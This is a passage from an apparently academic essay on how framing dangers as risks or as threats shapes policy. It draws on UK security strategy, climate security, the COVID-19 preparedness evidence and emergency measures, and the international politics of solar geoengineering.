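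Officials had another reason to use risk language for distant conflicts. People expect a government to respond to a threat, but it can weigh a risk and decide to do little. Officials therefore tended to call a faraway war a risk, and to call it a threat once they thought it might harm Britain directly, for example by giving terrorists a refuge. In 2012 a parliamentary committee looked for signs that the 2010 strategy had influenced later decisions, including the intervention in Libya, and found none.

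British policy on terrorism gives Corry some support. In 1998, defence planners listed terrorism among several risks to international stability. By 2002, after the September 11 attacks, they wrote of enemies and of defeating terrorists. Hammerstad and Boas find that the government justified measures such as detention without trial mostly by pointing to a direct and urgent threat, whereas Aradau and van Munster had explained them through precaution against risk. Exceptional measures and threat language went together, as Corry would expect. But the attacks could have led to both, so this doesn't show that the language led to the measures.

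Hammerstad and Boas also found that threat language dominated the forewords of the two main strategy documents of 2010, while the chapters mixed threat and risk language more evenly. Ministers probably wanted the forewords to attract attention, whereas the officials who wrote the chapters had to set priorities. A researcher who read only the forewords might therefore classify the strategy differently from one who read the full documents.

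### New language without much new policy

Security language can also spread without much effect on what governments do. Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues, in *Implications of transforming climate change risks into security risks*, studied 70 British policy and parliamentary documents and held a focus group with 23 security experts and senior policymakers in January 2015. Officials increasingly described climate change as a security issue, in terms of both threat and risk, but practice, programmes and funding had not changed accordingly. The government was even cutting support for renewable energy and energy efficiency.

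Part of the reason may be that officials often called climate change a "risk multiplier", which, as Chmutina and colleagues point out, makes existing methods seem sufficient if applied more intensively. Institutional routines mattered too. The national risk assessment looked five years ahead, while the climate risk assessment looked as far as 2100, so climate change did not appear as a separate danger in the national ranking. Focus group members thought that particular floods and storms changed security policy more than the long-term trend did. If they were right, these events may explain changes that researchers would otherwise attribute to language.

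In a similar case, Odeyemi (2021), in *Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security*, finds that riskification occurred in the UN Security Council's debates on climate change. His doctoral thesis from the same year, *Climate Risk and Climate Security*, covers meetings of the Council, the EU and the climate convention between 2001 and 2019, and finds attempts at both riskification and securitization.

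The practical results have been modest. Moe, in *From silos to synergies*, notes that the Council has no resolution formally placing climate security on its agenda and no budget for it. Kyed and Chambers (2026), in *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council*, nevertheless find the issue reflected in 11 missions. Corry would expect risk language to lead to this kind of gradual, routine work. But the veto could explain it equally well. Russia vetoed a resolution on climate and security in December 2021, and supporters of stronger action may have settled for routine work because they could get nothing more.

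### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would have one team classify the speeches and another record whether governments gained new powers, started permanent programmes or changed their budgets. The researchers would then compare governments facing the same danger and check the order of events. The rival explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
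|---|---|
| Language changes policy | New language comes first, and policy then changes even if the danger and the institutions stay the same |
| The topic determines both | Language and policy differ between topics, but on a single topic, threat and risk language lead to similar measures |
| Institutions choose language that suits them | Agencies decide what to do before they change their language, or do the same things whichever language they use |
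| Events change both | Places that suffer the same shock respond alike, even if their leaders describe it differently |

Suppose 200 coastal districts have the same laws and similar flood defences. After elections fought over schools and taxes, new leaders in 100 of them begin to call rising seas a threat to the district's survival. The number of those districts using emergency planning powers then rises from 10 to 25. In the other 100, where leaders still speak of risk, it rises from 10 to 15. Storms or national policy presumably explain an increase of about 5 in each group, so the new language may have led the other 10 districts to use these powers.

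The calculation works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Leaders who speak of threats may be those who already favor emergency powers and would have used them anyway. Researchers could address this problem by randomly assigning officials one of two briefings. Both would contain the same facts and probabilities, but one would describe rising seas as a threat to survival and the other as a set of conditions to manage. Each official would then divide a budget and decide which powers to request.

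If the two groups made different choices, the wording would be the likely cause. But officials in an experiment don't have to win a vote, find the money or face residents whose houses are in the way of a new sea wall. Even if the experiment showed that wording changes what officials want, researchers would still need the comparison of districts to find out whether it affects government policy.

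## Which framing prepares a society better? Evidence from pandemics

Governments had managed pandemics as a risk for years before COVID-19. In early 2020, most of them switched within a few weeks to treating COVID-19 as an emergency. The same countries therefore tried both approaches on the same danger, which rarely happens. The results are better evidence about the policies each framing is supposed to produce than about the effect of the words.

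### How Britain prepared for influenza

On paper, Britain was well prepared. It had a national risk register, a pandemic strategy, a stockpile of antiviral drugs and a programme of exercises. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, ranked it second, behind the United States.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry took evidence from 68 witnesses about these preparations. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concludes that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", because officials had planned for influenza. The public risk register of 2017 gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths for an influenza pandemic, but only up to 100 for a new infectious disease. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

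A planner who believed the lower figure had no reason to build a system that could test millions of people and trace their contacts, and Hallett criticizes the lack of one. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and paid too little attention to preventing the disease from spreading or to the response's effects on the economy and society. Ministers virtually abandoned it as soon as the virus arrived.

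The inquiry also found that Britain was unusually vulnerable because many people had heart disease, diabetes or obesity, health inequalities had widened, and hospitals and care homes were normally close to full. These conditions, which Corry would call constitutive causes, would have made almost any respiratory virus more deadly. British officials had concentrated on one hazard and neglected the conditions that would determine how much harm it did. The inquiry's findings are therefore stronger evidence against Britain's risk management than against riskification as Corry defines it.

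Exercises had exposed some of the gaps. In February 2016, health officials rehearsed the response to an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, and discussed quarantine and contact tracing. That October, a larger exercise called Cygnus simulated a severe influenza pandemic and showed that the country's plans were inadequate for one. When COVID-19 arrived, officials had completed only 8 of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

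Hallett wants governments to treat preparedness "in much the same way as we treat a threat from a hostile state". But most of her recommendations concern risk management, such as a permanent ministerial committee in each of the UK's governments. Like Sears, she wants to give the priority of a security threat to work that is largely precaution and resilience. The UK government has since created a single cabinet committee for resilience, opened its risk assessment to more outside challenge and designed a national programme of exercises.

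An inquiry into one country can't show how many lives better preparation would have saved. Investigators who look for flaws after a disaster will usually find some, and countries that did well may have had similar ones.

### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

At first, comparisons between countries made preparation look useless or even harmful. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, which counted deaths up to 1 July 2020, found that countries with higher index scores tended to have more deaths per million, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.31). *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle* points out that the United States ranked first but had more than twice the global average death rate, while Vietnam, Uruguay and Norway ranked lower and did better.

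Such comparisons can mislead because countries with good laboratories record more of their COVID-19 deaths and tend to have older populations, whom the virus was much more likely to kill. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate.

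Suppose the American rate was 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 15 per 1,000 people over 65. At those rates, a country with 9 million people under 65 and 1 million over 65 would have 9,000 + 15,000 = 24,000 deaths. If it actually had 36,000 excess deaths, its ratio would be 1.5, meaning 50 per cent more deaths than its age structure would suggest.

Ledesma and colleagues found almost no relationship between index scores and excess deaths before adjusting for age (r = 0.11). After the adjustment, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality (r = −0.39). Among countries with similar incomes, each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a 0.21 reduction in the age-adjusted excess mortality ratio, equal to about 12 per cent of the world average of 1.79.

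*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the result changing one correction at a time. It compares death rates 300 days after each country's first case, allowing for income:

| Deaths counted | Change in death rate for each extra 10% on the index | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | +3% | −7% to +14% |
| Corrected for missing deaths | −7% | −17% to +4% |
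| Also corrected for age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

The corrected results are still uncertain. When Ledesma's team replaced their estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. The team attributes this to those sources' greater reliance on reported deaths, but the result still depends on which estimates are used. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

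Independent work from New Zealand supports part of the finding. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson describe a study that used only the 2019 scores, which the pandemic could not have influenced, and analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other places. Outside the islands, higher scores predicted fewer deaths after the team allowed for income and corruption. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted 26.7 fewer. On islands, the score made no meaningful difference, and excess mortality averaged 59 per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere.

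Wealth may explain more of the pattern than these studies account for. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covered 59 countries with complete monthly death records. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. But the relationship weakened when the team analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that a high score is partly a sign of being a rich and well-governed country. It doesn't prove that preparation was useless, because a moderate effect is hard to detect once 59 countries are split into two groups.

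The separate parts of the index show the same pattern. The strongest predictor in Ledesma and colleagues' study was the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, public trust and inequality (r = −0.59). The score for emergency response operations had almost no relationship with deaths (r = −0.03). Background conditions thus seem to have mattered more than much of the specialized capacity for handling epidemics. This fits Corry's emphasis on constitutive causes, but it is hard for a health minister to act on, because a minister can buy masks within a year but can't make a whole government effective.

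### What emergency measures achieved

New Zealand ranked only 35th on the 2019 index, but its emergency measures were among the most successful in the world. Kirk and McDonald (2021) compare it with Britain and Australia in *The Politics of Exceptionalism*. New Zealand closed its border to non-residents when it had 28 cases, and announced a strict lockdown on 23 March 2020 with 102 cases and no deaths. Britain announced its lockdown the same day, after more than 300 deaths, and did not close its borders. New Zealand had recorded 25 deaths by the end of 2020, or 5 per million people, while Britain had recorded more than 77,000 by early January 2021, or roughly 1,150 per million.

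Acting early mattered. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, warned that cases could double every five days, which would have turned 102 cases into about 6,500 in a month.

Geography helped New Zealand, but Britain is an island too, so location was not enough. In *A proactive Covid-19 response associated with better health and economic outcomes*, Summers, Kerr and colleagues (2025) compared wealthy island states and found that those which tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it could do better on both health and the economy than those which only tried to slow it. New Zealand acted earliest on key measures and had the lowest median level of restrictions. Its severe early measures may therefore have spared people longer restrictions. The comparison covers only a few rich islands, though, and a country with long land borders might not have been able to do the same.

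The emergency also released money that routine preparation had never attracted. Britain spent about 70 billion pounds paying the wages of people who could not work. The United States and other governments ordered billions of dollars' worth of vaccines before anyone knew whether they were effective. British regulators authorized the first fully tested vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. But emergency money alone could not have produced a vaccine that quickly, because the developers relied on decades of research into messenger RNA and on earlier work on related coronaviruses, much of it with steady public funding.

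### Exceptional measures without the language of threat

The three countries are also a test of whether leaders need threat language to introduce exceptional measures. Most studies of securitization start with a speech and look for its consequences. Kirk and McDonald started with the lockdowns and border closures, then examined the statements the prime ministers made to justify them in the second half of March 2020.

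| Country | How leaders justified the measures | Situation at lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | A war against "an invisible killer" and the biggest threat for decades | More than 300 deaths |
| Australia | A battle, combined with talk of risk to vulnerable people | Before large rises in cases or deaths |
| New Zealand | A risk to manage through early action and solidarity | 102 cases and no deaths |

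Ardern did not use the word "threat" in either of her main lockdown speeches, yet she introduced powers that she said no New Zealand government had used before. In a poll during the lockdown, 87 per cent of New Zealanders approved of how the government was handling the virus. The language was least alarming where the danger was least visible. Securitization theory would suggest the reverse, since the leader there had the most persuading to do.

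In Britain, the government's language of war seems to have followed public opinion. Just before the government announced its emergency bill, a poll found that only 44 per cent of people thought it was handling the outbreak well, and only 36 per cent trusted the prime minister's advice on the outbreak. Around 200 scientists had signed a letter demanding stricter measures. Kirk and McDonald suggest that ministers used the language of war to show that they were taking the virus as seriously as the public already did.

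This is a difficult case for Corry, who expects talk of risk to justify lasting precaution. He could reply that Ardern was describing a direct cause of harm, whatever she called it. She warned that if the virus spread unchecked, "tens of thousands of New Zealanders will die", which sounds like a claim about a threat. The reply is plausible, but if researchers may reclassify risk language as threat language whenever drastic measures follow, no case could count against the theory. Ardern's audience had also spent weeks watching hospitals in Italy fill up, so events may have persuaded people more than any speech did.

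### The cost in rights and oversight

Lockdowns confined most people to their homes, closed schools and places of worship, and kept families from visiting dying relatives. They were also expensive. New Zealand's economy shrank by 12.2 per cent between April and June 2020, despite the country's success against the virus.

Parliaments had little say at first. Britain's emergency bill, which allowed officials to detain people, ban gatherings and close ports, became law within a week of its introduction. Ministers imposed the lockdown under a separate public health law from 1984, and the House of Commons first debated the lockdown rules more than five weeks after they took effect. In Hungary, parliament let the government rule by decree without a time limit. Parliament withdrew that power in June 2020, but further states of emergency followed, and in 2022 the government replaced the one based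 on COVID-19 with another based on the war in Ukraine.

The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, tracked how governments in 144 countries violated democratic standards during the pandemic. Violations included emergency measures without a time limit, discriminatory rules, abusive enforcement, limits on the legislature and restrictions on the media. The institute found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths. This suggests that governments could protect people without silencing journalists or sidelining parliament. It doesn't mean that restrictions failed, because a proportionate lockdown does not count as a violation.

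It matters whom the measures protected as well as how harsh they were. Some scholars distinguish progressive securitization, which widens concern to people across borders and leaves room for dissent, from regressive securitization, which protects the nation and its territory and treats outsiders as the danger. Much of the response to COVID-19 was regressive. European governments closed national borders even when infections were concentrated in particular regions, and American and Chinese officials blamed each other's countries for the virus.

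Vaccines followed the same pattern. According to a policy brief for T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advises the G20, the main international programme aimed to vaccinate 20 per cent of the world's population by the end of 2021 but could not raise enough money, while rich countries put their own citizens first.

New Zealand shows how hard it can be to sort a real case into one category. Ardern asked people to "be kind" and avoided blaming foreigners, which seems progressive, but her policy depended on a closed border. The government rationed places in quarantine so tightly that many New Zealanders abroad could not get home. In 2022, the High Court ruled that part of this system had unjustifiably limited citizens' right to return.

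### How quickly the emergency and the attention ended

Most emergency pandemic powers in democracies ended, unlike the counter-terrorism measures de Londras describes. England lifted its last domestic legal restrictions in February 2022, and the following month most of the temporary powers in Britain's emergency act expired under a two-year limit that parliament had set. WHO declared the global health emergency over in May 2023.

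The money and attention faded too. Governments set up a Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare for the next outbreak. The brief for T20 Brasil puts pledges at 2 billion dollars, compared with a proposed 10.5 billion. Britain's wage scheme alone had cost more than 40 times as much as those pledges. The epidemiologist in Nathan and Hyams's interviews had expected a disaster to change this, but the pandemic has so far had only a limited effect on preparedness spending.

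### How WHO rules combine the two approaches

International health law has long required both routine preparation and a response to emergencies. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, oblige states to maintain the capacity to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. They also allow WHO's director-general to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". He did so for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, but many governments took drastic action only after 11 March, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, a term that had no legal force.

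Governments amended the regulations in 2024, adding a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". The changes took effect for most countries in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. A pandemic emergency is a public health emergency of international concern that is caused by a communicable disease and requires stronger international action. The disease must also be spreading widely between countries, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social and economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so.

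A declaration does not suspend anyone's rights or give WHO power over governments. The director-general can recommend measures, but the recommendations aren't binding and expire after three months unless renewed. The rules let WHO act quickly and publicly signal an emergency, while leaving exceptional powers to national law and setting no end date for the duties to prepare.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, goes further. WHO describes it as legally binding. It commits countries to continuing work on prevention, disease surveillance and health systems. It also provides for a system in which countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting vaccines and medicines. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their production, at least half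 of it as a donation.

None of this is in force yet. Countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt an annex detailing the sharing system, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments still had no final text for the annex in November 2026 and aim to submit one to the assembly in May 2027.

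One unsettled question is which pathogens the system should cover. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) quotes a September draft that covers any pathogen able to spread continuously among humans and cause a "pandemic emergency". Under that wording, the definition of an emergency would also determine what countries have to share in ordinary times. Some delegations told the group that, with the stakes so high, they saw no reason to rush. The delay shows the weakness of preparing between emergencies, because the next pandemic could begin before countries reach an agreement.

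### What one pandemic can show about other catastrophes

The studies cover up to 189 countries and territories, but all concern the same virus, and a different pathogen might have produced a different ranking. COVID-19 mostly killed older people, whereas the influenza of 1918 killed many young adults. Britain's stockpile of antiviral drugs did little against a coronavirus but might have saved many lives in an influenza pandemic, and the inquiry would then have had less to criticize.

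COVID-19 was also mild compared with the worst possibilities. It killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected, and electricity, water and food supplies kept working. Nurses, lorry drivers and power station engineers went to work because the danger to most of them was modest. If a virus killed a third of those it infected, many might stay at home, and a lockdown that relied on deliveries could fail. Waiting eleven months for a vaccine would then be much harder. The pandemic is therefore weak evidence about whether emergency government would survive such conditions, but it is a reason to prepare protective equipment and essential services beforehand.

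The comparison between New Zealand and Britain depends on some places having escaped the worst of the disease. A disaster that ruined harvests everywhere would affect every country, and closing the border could make matters worse for an island that imports its food.

The virus caused visible deaths within weeks, which persuaded people to accept restrictions, and governments could expect to lift them once vaccines arrived. Slow catastrophes such as climate change offer neither advantage. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell by only about 5 per cent in 2020, when much of the world was under lockdown for part of the year, and they had almost recovered a year later. Staying at home for a few months can interrupt the spread of a virus, but it does not replace the power stations, vehicles and heating systems that produce most emissions.

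## Who decides under each framing? The dispute over solar geoengineering

Lockdowns did little to slow climate change, but solar geoengineering could start to cool the planet within months. This involves deliberately reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the best-known version, aircraft would spray tiny particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, much as large volcanic eruptions do. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) reports strong evidence for the cooling, but adds that it would be uneven and would change rainfall in ways that models can't reliably predict for each region.

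The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Carbon dioxide would stay in the air and go on acidifying the oceans. If the particles had been offsetting 1 °C of warming and the flights suddenly stopped, most of that warming could return within a decade or two, much faster than the climate is warming now. Researchers call this termination shock.

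Some supporters of solar geoengineering want to compare its risks with those of a hotter planet, while others want to hold it ready for a climate emergency. The two approaches give influence to different experts and make different objections seem relevant. National security officials have concerns that neither approach covers well.

### Comparing the risks with and without it

IRGC's *A risk-risk assessment framework for solar radiation modification* (2021) asks whether the world would be better off with or without the technology, and who would win and lose. *Practical Paths to Risk-Risk Analysis of Solar Radiation Modification* proposes answering such questions by estimating the likelihood, size, timing and distribution of the harms under each option and then comparing the options. According to Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023), the US National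 Academy of Sciences, the UN Environment Programme and the White House science office had all adopted this approach by mid-2023.

The physicist David Keith and his colleagues have tried to compare the deaths solar geoengineering would prevent with those it would cause. In *Towards quantitative comparison between the benefits and harms of solar geoengineering*, Keith describes combining two climate models with statistics on how temperature affects death rates, then adding earlier estimates of deaths from air pollution and from cancers caused by ultraviolet light. Keith and Harding report that cooling would save lives in hotter regions and cause deaths in cooler ones, with the benefits concentrated among poorer people. They add that any such result depends on how governments use the technology.

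This approach gives most of the influence to climate scientists, epidemiologists and economists. The calculation can include a doctor's worry about skin cancer, but mostly not a government's distrust of whoever flies the aircraft. Suppose the particles prevented 300,000 deaths a year in hot countries and caused 60,000 in cool ones. The net benefit would be 240,000 lives a year, but that would not determine who may impose the 60,000 deaths.

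Comparing risks like this is not quite riskification in Corry's sense, because the particles would not remove greenhouse gases, the main condition that makes climate harm possible.

### Holding it ready for an emergency

In 2006 the chemist Paul Crutzen called for research into reflecting sunlight in case the climate heated drastically. Three years later, the foreword to a report by Britain's Royal Society described geoengineering as a possible "plan B" if emission cuts came too late.

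Corry (2017) argues in *The international politics of geoengineering* that treating geoengineering as a Plan B has narrowed the debate. This framing favours fast methods, because nobody would use geoengineering until emission cuts had failed. It also encourages researchers to compare geoengineering with unchecked warming instead of with successful cuts. Above all, people who call something a fallback assume it will be easier to carry out than the original plan. Supporters blame politics for the failure of emission cuts but rarely ask whether politics would obstruct geoengineering too.

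Whoever can persuade others that an emergency has begun gains influence. Floyd concluded in 2023 that solar geoengineering could be justified if the climate threat became large enough and the cause was just, but someone would still have to decide when those conditions had been met.

Keith and Douglas MacMartin proposed in 2015 to start solar geoengineering early and gradually, without waiting for an emergency. It would offset at most half of humanity's warming influence and continue only while the results were acceptable. According to Corry, Keith thinks that people who claim an imminent catastrophe are trying to avoid a debate about trade-offs. In this case, a supporter of risk management is trying to reopen a question that others had closed by invoking an emergency.

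### Why Plan B might be no easier than Plan A

Corry's main concern is what he calls the "security hazard", in which a technology meant to reduce future risks creates security problems that defeat its purpose.

Most climate modellers assume a single planner who acts for the whole world, which is a problem because one country could act alone if the technology is cheap. Suppose three countries want the planet cooled by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 °C, and each suffers harm equal to the square of the difference between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. A planner would choose 1 °C, for a total harm of 0.5 (0.25 + 0 + 0.25). If the country that wants 1.5 °C acts alone, total harm rises to 1.25 (1 + 0.25 + 0). Economists call this the free-driver problem. Some early estimates put the cost of the particles at only 1 to 8 billion dollars a year, though others dispute them as too low.

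To prevent this, governments would have to agree on how much cooling to aim for and perhaps compensate the losers, which would involve the same kind of bargaining that has slowed emission cuts. Corry thinks a war over the climate is unlikely and that long, difficult negotiations are much more likely.

Solar geoengineering could also give climate politics the enemy it has lacked. If a few governments deliberately reduced sunlight, others could blame them for the weather. Suppose 30 countries would normally suffer a severe drought or flood in a given year, and the particles prevent ten of these disasters but cause two new ones. All 22 countries that suffered a disaster could then blame those governments. It would be very hard to prove which two were right, and the ten countries that escaped might never know it. Such accusations could make it harder to agree on emission cuts.

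Even without conflict or accusations, governments would have to manage sunlight routinely. Corry reports fears that this would require a permanent central authority with little democratic control.

Corry draws on theories of international relations, since nobody has deployed the technology on a scale he could study. He shows how the plan could go wrong, but not how likely this is. He also accepts that a sense of danger might give climate policy more urgency. He does not reject further research, but he wants assessments to include the political risks of geoengineering as well as the environmental ones.

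### What security experts worry about

In *Scientific models versus power politics*, Corry, McLaren and Kornbech (2024) tested some of these ideas by interviewing 19 security experts from the United States, Denmark, Canada, Britain, Russia and NATO, including serving military advisers, retired officers and academics. Each expert read a short description of solar geoengineering drawn from a National Academies report, then discussed what they would need to know to judge its effect on security. The researchers also used notes from eight workshops with security professionals and officials.

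The experts saw the technology very differently from most climate researchers:

| | Common view in climate research | Security experts' view |
|---|---|---|
| What it offers | A benefit for the whole world | Leverage over other countries |
| Why states would develop it | To reduce climate risk | Because they distrust their rivals |
| The problem with uncertainty | Scientists need more knowledge | Opponents can exploit it for disinformation |

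The experts worried that if a state could direct the cooling precisely, others would fear a weapon, and that if it couldn't, they would fear accidents and false accusations. Better models would therefore not necessarily reassure them. In 2010, Russian media had already carried rumours that American "climate weapons" were causing heatwaves and forest fires.

Some climate analysts think sabotage to cause termination shock is unlikely because the saboteur would suffer from the warming too. Several interviewees objected that states sometimes accept harm to themselves in order to threaten others. Many brought up counter-geoengineering (measures to cancel the cooling) without being asked. Most expected governments to restrain one another mainly through threats rather than shared rules.

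The interviews can't show how likely any of this is. The researchers found their interviewees through contacts in Arctic security, so the sample leaves out China and most of the developing world. Most interviewees knew little about the technology beforehand, and people whose job is to look for threats usually find some. Corry and colleagues acknowledge that this suspicion is part of the problem. But the interviews are good evidence of how defence ministries might first react, which matters if their reactions could start a race to develop the technology.

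### When climate policy is the threat

A government can also treat action against climate change as the danger. *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!* (McLaren and Corry, 2023) takes its title from a remark attributed to the first President Bush at the time of the 1992 Rio summit. In this version of securitization, the referent object is a way of life that depends on fossil fuels, including the freedom to drive, fly and eat meat. Rapid emission cuts, climate protesters and people displaced by warming can then appear to threaten it.

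McLaren and Corry draw on laws, court records, journalism and earlier research, mostly from Western countries. In the first three months of 2021, American state legislators proposed more than 30 bills to restrict protest. Britain's Public Order Act of 2023 made it a crime for protesters to attach themselves to objects or dig tunnels in certain circumstances. A home secretary had earlier accused environmental protesters of undermining "our way of life and our freedoms".

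McLaren and Corry argue that politicians who defend such a way of life will prefer promised technologies to rapid emissions cuts. Petrol rationing would disrupt people's lives immediately, whereas a promise of cleaner aircraft lets them keep flying. Solar geoengineering would fit this pattern especially well, because it might reduce some of the damage without requiring anyone to burn less fuel. Critics have long worried that the technology could act like insurance and make people careless about emissions. McLaren and Corry add that fear of losing a way of life could have the same effect.

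The evidence that governments have used security language against protesters is fairly strong, though they would probably have wanted to stop people blocking motorways whatever the protest was about. The link to geoengineering is mostly a prediction. McLaren and Corry saw little sign of states rushing to adopt the technology, and some later events count against the prediction. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 banned atmospheric releases intended to change the weather, temperature or sunlight. Republican majorities passed both laws, although their party has generally defended fossil fuels.

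### The defence of comparing risks

Keith thinks the security dangers are "grossly overstated". In SRM360's *Different Takes*, a 2026 collection of four expert opinions, he argues that particles in the stratosphere spread slowly and widely, so nobody could aim them at a particular country or hide them. He expects the economic effects on major countries to differ by no more than a few per cent of their output, which he considers small compared with the possible effects of trade policy.

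Josh Horton, who studies the politics of solar geoengineering, agrees in the same collection that it can't be a weapon. But he thinks it could indirectly make violence more likely by worsening disputes in the Arctic or between the United States and China. Some security specialists also reject the more dramatic scenarios. After British newspapers imagined a Russian attack using the technology, Sikorsky's *A Dose of Realism* (2025) called the scenario unlikely and a distraction from more realistic problems.

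These replies address the fear of weather weapons better than the fear of distrust. A government can accuse a neighbour of causing its drought without proof, and people can believe that weather weapons exist even if they don't.

Defenders can also include political dangers in the comparison. SRM360's *Risk-risk analysis* says that a full analysis, though difficult in practice, should cover several possible policies, indirect effects and the distribution of harm. Suppose unchecked warming would do 100 units of harm and the particles would reduce this to 60, but a sudden stop would add 400. The particles would be worth using only if the chance of a sudden stop were below 10 per cent (60 + 0.10 × 400 = 100). If governments could instead cut emissions enough to reduce the harm to 80, the chance would have to be below 5 per cent.

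No climate model can supply that probability, because it depends on wars, elections and budgets. No calculation can show which emission cuts governments would otherwise have made, either. The example still helps critics and supporters see exactly what they disagree about. It also suggests one advantage of Keith's gradual plan, since a smaller programme would do less damage if it stopped.

McLaren (2024), in *Anticipating Risk*, finds practical and ethical faults in existing proposals for such comparisons but suggests ways to make them useful. *Expertise at the Limits of Quantified Risk* is more doubtful about relying on experts' calculations, because scientists understand so little about when the climate might respond abruptly. A critic of the framework for managing overshoot made a similar complaint.

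### Research, money and rules in 2026

In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik on intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more open but remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. The organizer, a philanthropic programme called Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies, still uses the language of emergency in its name. A month earlier, a scientist told a New York panel that solar geoengineering should be a serious option (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026). Hundreds of other researchers have signed a proposed non-use agreement that calls for an end to public funding.

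Solar geoengineering still attracts public and private money. In 2025, a British government research agency committed about 57 million pounds to studying ways of cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing particles and equipment to release them, raised 60 million dollars the same year. Corry and colleagues had already noted that some of its funding had links to the Israeli military and security industry. The interviewees expected rival governments to notice details like this, though the links don't show that the company has military aims.

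International rules have not kept up. The 1976 treaty on weather modification doesn't cover peaceful uses, and the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither. Lazard warns that states and companies increasingly appear to be seeking a strategic advantage. But *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the planet's temperature. That would make the free-driver problem less worrying, though it wouldn't prevent a race between major powers.

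### Which questions security language reopened

The security experts raised political questions that most climate modellers had left out. They asked who would control the aircraft, why anyone should trust those people, and what would happen if a war interrupted the flights. Experts can raise such questions without securitizing the technology. Most of the interviewees wanted open international research under early regulation rather than emergency powers.

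But their answers left many people out of the decision. The interviewees considered a deal between great powers the most likely route to deployment, and one expert thought an agreement would need at least the United States, Russia and China. Small island states and countries that depend on the monsoon would have little say in such a deal. If the technology became a military secret, even citizens of the great powers might learn little about it. Burgess Langshaw Power, another contributor to SRM360's collection, therefore wants armed forces to follow the research but have no part in developing or deploying the technology.

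In 2021, representatives of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, objected to a Harvard team's plan to test equipment over northern Sweden, and the test never took place. A comparison of risks would treat the Saami mainly as a small population in a cold region. One of the security experts expected Indigenous or subsistence communities to disrupt geoengineering, possibly "even to level of insurrection". Under either framing, the Saami could influence the result, as a population to count or a possible danger, without anyone having to ask for their consent.
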